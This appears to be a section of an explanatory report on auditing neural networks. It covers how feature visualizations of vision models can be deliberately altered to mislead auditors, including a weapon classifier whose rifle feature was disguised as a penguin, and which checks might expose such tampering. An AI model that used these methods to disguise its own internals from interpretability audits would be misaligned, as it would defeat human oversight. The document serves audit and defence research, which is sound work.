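As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to make the feature visualizations of InceptionV1 or CLIP misleading, so any misleading ones are accidental. But a company that wants its network to pass an audit might make the network's visualizations misleading on purpose. Checks that catch accidental problems may not detect changes made by someone who knows about the checks.

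### How little an alteration disturbs

Geirhos and colleagues altered two networks so that their feature visualizations were misleading. In InceptionV1, they changed the visualizations of all the units in the last layer. In one version, each unit had the visualization of a different category. They could also make a unit's visualization show any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, or about 200 fewer photographs classified correctly. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units in one intermediate layer nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy didn't change.

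These results are possible because optimized images differ so much from photographs that a network can respond to the two in unrelated ways. The network's accuracy depends only on its responses to photographs. Feature visualization is unreliable by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on the images that matter.

They assumed that the supplier can change the network freely but can't influence how the investigator makes the visualizations. They thought this might rarely be plausible and meant the alterations mainly as a proof of concept. But if a network uses a protected attribute such as gender, and removing that bias would make it less accurate, the developer has a reason to hide the bias instead.

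Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) give a more troubling example in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They used a transformer version of CLIP to build a classifier that detects weapons in photographs, and deliberately trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. Inside CLIP, they found a feature for assault rifles, a pattern across many neurons whose visualization clearly showed a rifle. After they altered the network, the visualization showed a gentoo penguin. The classifier still classified assault rifles as harmless and recognized 98% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

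An auditor who traces the classifier's "not a weapon" answers back to the features behind them would correctly find that this feature counts strongly towards "not a weapon". That finding would be alarming if the feature's visualization showed a rifle, but it looks sensible when the visualization shows a penguin.

Bareeva and colleagues also found that alterations tend to reduce accuracy less in larger networks. Among the 16 classifiers they altered, which varied in depth and width, accuracy fell by about 51 points in the shallowest and narrowest but only about 2 points in the deepest and widest. Large size therefore probably offers little protection against alterations meant to mislead.

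### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much an investigator can learn from any visualization of this type. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$, with minimum $f_{\min}$ and maximum $f_{\max}$. Suppose the optimization works perfectly, so the investigator knows both values and an image that produces each. The investigator must then predict the activation on some other image.

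One rule is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint, $m$. Every activation lies between the two extremes, so this guess is never wrong by more than half the range, $h$:

$$m - h \le f(x) \le m + h.$$

The theorem states that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range on every image. However well a rule works for one unit, there is another unit with the same two images and the same two values for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

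An example with a single variable shows why. Let $x$ be the contrast of a drawn arc, from 0 for a blank image to 1 for full contrast, and take two neurons:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le 0.5\\ 196x - 96 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 196x & x \le 0.5\\ 4x + 96 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both neurons output 0 for the blank image and 100 for the arc at full contrast, so a perfect optimizer returns the same pair of images for both. But at half contrast, the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 98. Any single prediction for half contrast is therefore wrong by at least 48 for one of them. As the two outputs get closer to 0 and 100, this minimum error approaches 50, half the range.

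Geirhos and colleagues proved in a second theorem that the investigator can't even tell whether an arc at half contrast gives an activation nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

Knowing something general about the neuron often doesn't help. Both functions in the example rise steadily and consist of straight pieces, so an investigator who knew this could not use it to tell them apart. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, the error that no prediction method can rule out shrinks from half the range to a quarter. Perfect prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable, but these are far simpler than any neuron of interest. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest building networks whose structure makes visualizations more trustworthy, instead of trying to explain a network without knowing anything about it.

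The theorem describes the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units like these, but they point out that very simple functions serve as counterexamples, so training could easily produce them. Still, people who used visualizations to predict which photographs would activate a neuron did much better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but not success in particular cases. However, there is no known way to tell in advance which neurons have reliable visualizations.

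The worst case matters more for an altered network. After ordinary training, an investigator can reasonably hope that it is rare. But when someone has deliberately shaped a neuron's responses, evidence about what training usually produces no longer applies to that neuron.

The theorem doesn't directly cover an investigator who has also measured the neuron's responses. In the example, a single test at half contrast tells the neurons apart. Geirhos and colleagues say their result extends to someone who knows the several photographs that activate a neuron most, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ near them. The same reasoning applies to any limited set of measurements, unless something restricts what the function does between the measured points.

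Such a restriction makes measurements much more informative. If an activation can't change by more than 196 per unit of contrast, measuring it at every hundredth of a unit is enough to estimate every value in between to within 1. The curve researchers did something like this when they drew arcs over a fine grid of radii and orientations. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and no grid could cover all possible combinations of them. Measurements therefore narrow down a neuron's activations well only for the kinds of image the investigator tried.

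An investigator who has all the weights can calculate the neuron's response to any possible image exactly, so the theorem no longer limits what they can know. The difficulty is choosing which images to try, or finding a description of the calculation that is short enough to understand.

### Comparing the visualization with photographs

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the full set of checks on an altered network. Bareeva and colleagues tested the simplest check, which is to look at the photographs that activate the feature most. This report's assessment of the other checks is mostly reasoning about what they would show.

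Photographs can reveal that a visualization is misleading. The supplier needs the network to keep working on ordinary images, so the altered neuron will often respond to them much as it did before. The photographs that activate it then show what it really detects, while the visualization shows something else.

Bareeva and colleagues tried this on the rifle feature and on a ResNet-50 unit that detects wolf spiders. They had altered the spider unit so that its visualization resembled a Dalmatian. For each, they listed the 100 test photographs with the highest activations before and after the alteration, then divided the number of photographs on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the spider unit, so about 91 and 72 of the 100 photographs stayed on the list.

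None of the rifle feature's top 100 photographs showed a gentoo penguin. Only one of the spider unit's top 100 showed a Dalmatian, but it was the most activating one. Someone who checked the visualization against only that photograph would have seen a Dalmatian in both and felt reassured. The top nine photographs were enough to reveal the spiders.

An auditor wouldn't have the original network, but could see the disagreement between the photographs and the visualization using only the altered one. The photographs would have to include whatever the feature responds to, since a collection with no assault rifles couldn't show that a feature responds to them. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on labelled test images and may work less well on unfamiliar ones. An auditor should therefore gather the photographs independently of the supplier.

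Geirhos and colleagues note that a network can also be altered to change its most activating photographs, citing a 2024 study by Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues that did this.

Sampling photographs across the full range of activation should make such an alteration harder to hide. If it affects only the few highest activations, photographs from the middle of the range will still show the neuron's original subject. If it changes the neuron's responses throughout the range, the neuron has in effect become a different detector, and the photographs correctly show what it detects. But the rest of the network may still do whatever the supplier wanted to hide, and one neuron's photographs can't reveal that.

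A mismatch between photographs and a visualization doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the network, because unaltered networks produce mismatches too. CLIP's Africa neuron responds most strongly to flags and moderately to faces. In InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations and photographs of the same category activate quite different neurons through most of the layers. Whatever its cause, a mismatch is still a good reason to reject the label that the visualization suggested.

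### Drawing what the visualization suggests

Drawings are neither photographs nor optimized images, so it is hard to predict how an altered network will respond to them. Geirhos and colleagues report evidence that their alterations did not change the networks' behaviour on images unlike those in the training data. If this also holds for line drawings, an altered curve neuron would respond to drawn arcs as it did before, whatever its visualization showed.

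Testing a neuron with drawings is better at refuting a false label than at finding the true one. Suppose a network has been altered so that a curve neuron's visualization shows a grid of squares. If the investigator draws squares of many sizes and the neuron doesn't respond, that is evidence against the label "square detector", but it gives no reason to try arcs. The unaltered visualization would have suggested arcs, but now the investigator has to get the idea from somewhere else, most likely from photographs.

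The investigator could also start from the visualization and simplify it in stages. Curve neurons still respond to an arc without the opposite colours and short perpendicular lines that appear in their visualizations. If a neuron responds strongly to an optimized picture of a penguin but hardly at all to any plain drawing or photograph of one, it probably doesn't detect penguins.

Printed words allow a much wider search if the network can read. Goh and colleagues ran pictures of thousands of English words through CLIP without first guessing which ones would matter. A similar search on the rifle feature might have ranked "rifle" and "gun" near the top, and an auditor would have noticed that these words have nothing to do with penguins. This would work only if the feature responds to the written name as well as to photographs, which Bareeva and colleagues didn't test. The search would also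 miss features for things with no common name.

### Reading weights that someone may have changed

Reading weights requires no test images, so it doesn't matter whether the network responds differently to optimized images and photographs. It can also expose crude alterations. Some methods add new parts to the network, which Bareeva and colleagues point out are easy to find by inspecting the architecture. Their own method changes only the values of the weights, not the architecture.

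For a neuron such as 3b:379, the weights might still contradict a false visualization. If the picture showed a penguin but the largest incoming weights came from small curve detectors and formed an arc, the picture would be hard to believe. The curve neurons' weights should also be roughly rotated copies of one another, so an investigator could check whether one neuron doesn't fit the pattern. But even the unaltered network has many small weights that nobody can explain, and a change among those would be hard to spot.

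An investigator could misread a genuine weight if someone had also altered the visualizations of the earlier neurons. Anyone who suspects this can start at the first layer, where the inputs are pixel colours, and use photographs and drawings to work out what each later layer detects. This is slow but possible for a neuron a few layers up.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, report that circuits found automatically by pruning largely survived when the network was altered to change both its visualizations and its top photographs, but that a further alteration aimed at the circuits changed them too. Bareeva and colleagues question whether such alterations change only the explanation, because they preserve the network's accuracy without explicitly preserving its internal activations. If the network does work differently afterwards, the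 new circuit may describe it accurately. Neither paper tests a circuit that people have traced and rebuilt by hand, as the OpenAI group did for curves.

### Removing the suspicious feature

Interventions test how the rest of the network uses a neuron or feature, so they can contradict a label in a different way. An auditor who believes that the rifle feature detects penguins would expect removing it to change the classifier's answers on photographs of penguins but not on photographs of rifles. According to Bareeva and colleagues, the feature contributes strongly to the classifier's answer on rifles. Removing it should therefore change some of those answers, contrary to what the auditor expects.

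The experiment works only if the auditor includes photographs of rifles. It would be safer to remove the feature, run the network on a large and varied collection of photographs, and look at which answers change most, because the auditor then doesn't need the visualization to suggest what to test. This still can't reveal an effect on photographs outside the collection, and it may reveal nothing if other features have the same effect.

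Artificially raising a neuron's activation is probably a less reliable test of an altered network than removing the neuron. The supplier only has to preserve the network's behaviour on ordinary images, so the network's response in a state that no photograph would produce may show very little about how it handles real ones. The check on CLIP's emotion equations has this weakness because it raised neurons' activations on a blank image.

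### Curve neurons and multimodal neurons

If someone altered InceptionV1 so that 3b:379 had a false visualization, an investigator who repeated the whole curve study would have a good chance of noticing. Much of the study's evidence doesn't rely on optimized images, including the tests with drawn arcs and rotated photographs and the pattern of incoming weights. The neuron is also close enough to the input that the investigator could work out from scratch what the earlier layers do.

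Nobody has tested these checks on a network altered to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues altered the last layer of InceptionV1 and an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, and Bareeva and colleagues mostly altered units in the last layer. Neurons near the input may be harder to disguise because they carry out simpler calculations, but neither group tested that for curve detectors. The curve-detector study also took months to examine ten neurons, and few auditors could examine a network with thousands at that rate.

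An altered copy of CLIP's RN50x4 would be harder to expose. Goh and colleagues surveyed most of its neurons by looking at visualizations, the most activating photographs and the most activating words, and researchers have since manipulated two of those three in other networks. Goh and colleagues sorted photographs from the full range of activation for only three neurons. They didn't trace a circuit from the pixels to any multimodal neuron, so a false visualization can't be checked against an account of the incoming weights. Working upward from the first layer would mean explaining nearly the whole image network.

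The CLIP neurons are easier to audit in some ways, because an auditor could search with printed words and remove neurons that are very close to the output. The auditor would still need to do this for each neuron of interest. The published claim that 76% of sampled neurons are interpretable doesn't show how many would pass these checks.

This raises the question of whether the same methods would deserve as much trust on another network. It doesn't cast doubt on the published results, because OpenAI had trained CLIP itself, and InceptionV1 was a well-known public network that nobody had an obvious reason to disguise.

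### How much agreement between checks is worth

The curve researchers argued that they were unlikely to have missed anything big if all their methods agreed. Olah and colleagues considered even two methods, feature visualization and dataset photographs, "already quite a strong argument" in the case of a neuron that detects dogs' heads. This reasoning can reasonably be extended to altered networks, because a supplier trying to hide a neuron's subject would have to fool every method at once, and each additional method makes that harder. Bareeva and colleagues' results fit this argument, since one extra check exposed both of their false visualizations.

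Geirhos and colleagues are less confident, warning that even visualizations combined with photographs may not be reliable, because people can manipulate both. Their objection applies however many methods people have fooled so far. Agreement between checks counts as evidence only because a false claim would probably fail at least one of them, and that expectation comes from experience with unaltered networks. Olah and colleagues judged their evidence by the standards they understood neuroscientists to use, but neuroscientists don't have to worry that someone has altered an animal's brain to mislead them.

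The earlier invented example, with pass rates of 90% for a true claim and 30% for a false one, gives a sense of how much difference this makes. Seven independent passes multiplied the odds on the claim by about 2,200. Now suppose that if the claim is false, there is a probability $q$ that someone has altered the network so that each check passes 90% of the time anyway. Seven passes then multiply the odds by

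$$\frac{0.9^7}{(1-q)\,0.3^7 + q\,0.9^7}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, this comes to about 690, which is still very strong evidence. If $q$ is 5%, it is only about 20. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed $1/q$.

This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes an alteration that defeats all seven checks, which nobody has demonstrated. If a supplier can fool visualizations but not drawings or weights, the checks that use drawings and weights keep their full value. Convergence makes deception harder, by an amount nobody has measured, but it can't outweigh a serious suspicion that the supplier prepared the network for exactly these tests.

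### Whose network it is

For people who train a network themselves, $q$ is usually tiny, because they know what the training aimed for and have no reason to deceive themselves. The remaining risks are accidental, and the checks were designed for those. People who start from someone else's weights, or whose training data others could interfere with, have somewhat less control. Someone who downloads a public network can at least compare the file with the original release.

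Deliberate alteration is more of a concern when the network comes from a company with a stake in the result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for auditors who did not train the network, such as regulators. Using a different version of the method may not help much, because Bareeva and colleagues' alteration worked against several versions, and their preliminary results suggest it also works against a more recent one.

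The checks auditors can run depend heavily on their access. If they have the weights and can choose their own images, they can make every comparison described above. If they can only submit images and receive activations from the supplier, they can still test photographs, drawings and words, but they have to trust that the activations come from the right network. If the supplier provides only finished visualizations and a selection of photographs, it can mislead auditors through its choice of pictures, without altering the network.

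Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm. This advice makes sense in all these cases, but it is easier to follow with a network that hasn't been altered to mislead. Visualizations of such a network are usually a helpful source of hypotheses. If the network comes from an interested party, an auditor should also look for hypotheses in photographs and words, and test each one on images that played no part in suggesting it.

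Such a test would have been simple for the weapon classifier. Bareeva and colleagues measured how often a random photograph of a given subject activates the feature more than a random photograph of something else. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. After the alteration, the feature scored 0.62 for gentoo penguins and 1.00 for assault rifles. An auditor who measured the penguin score with some photographs would have had good reason to doubt the label, but would still have needed to check what else activated the feature to find the rifles.
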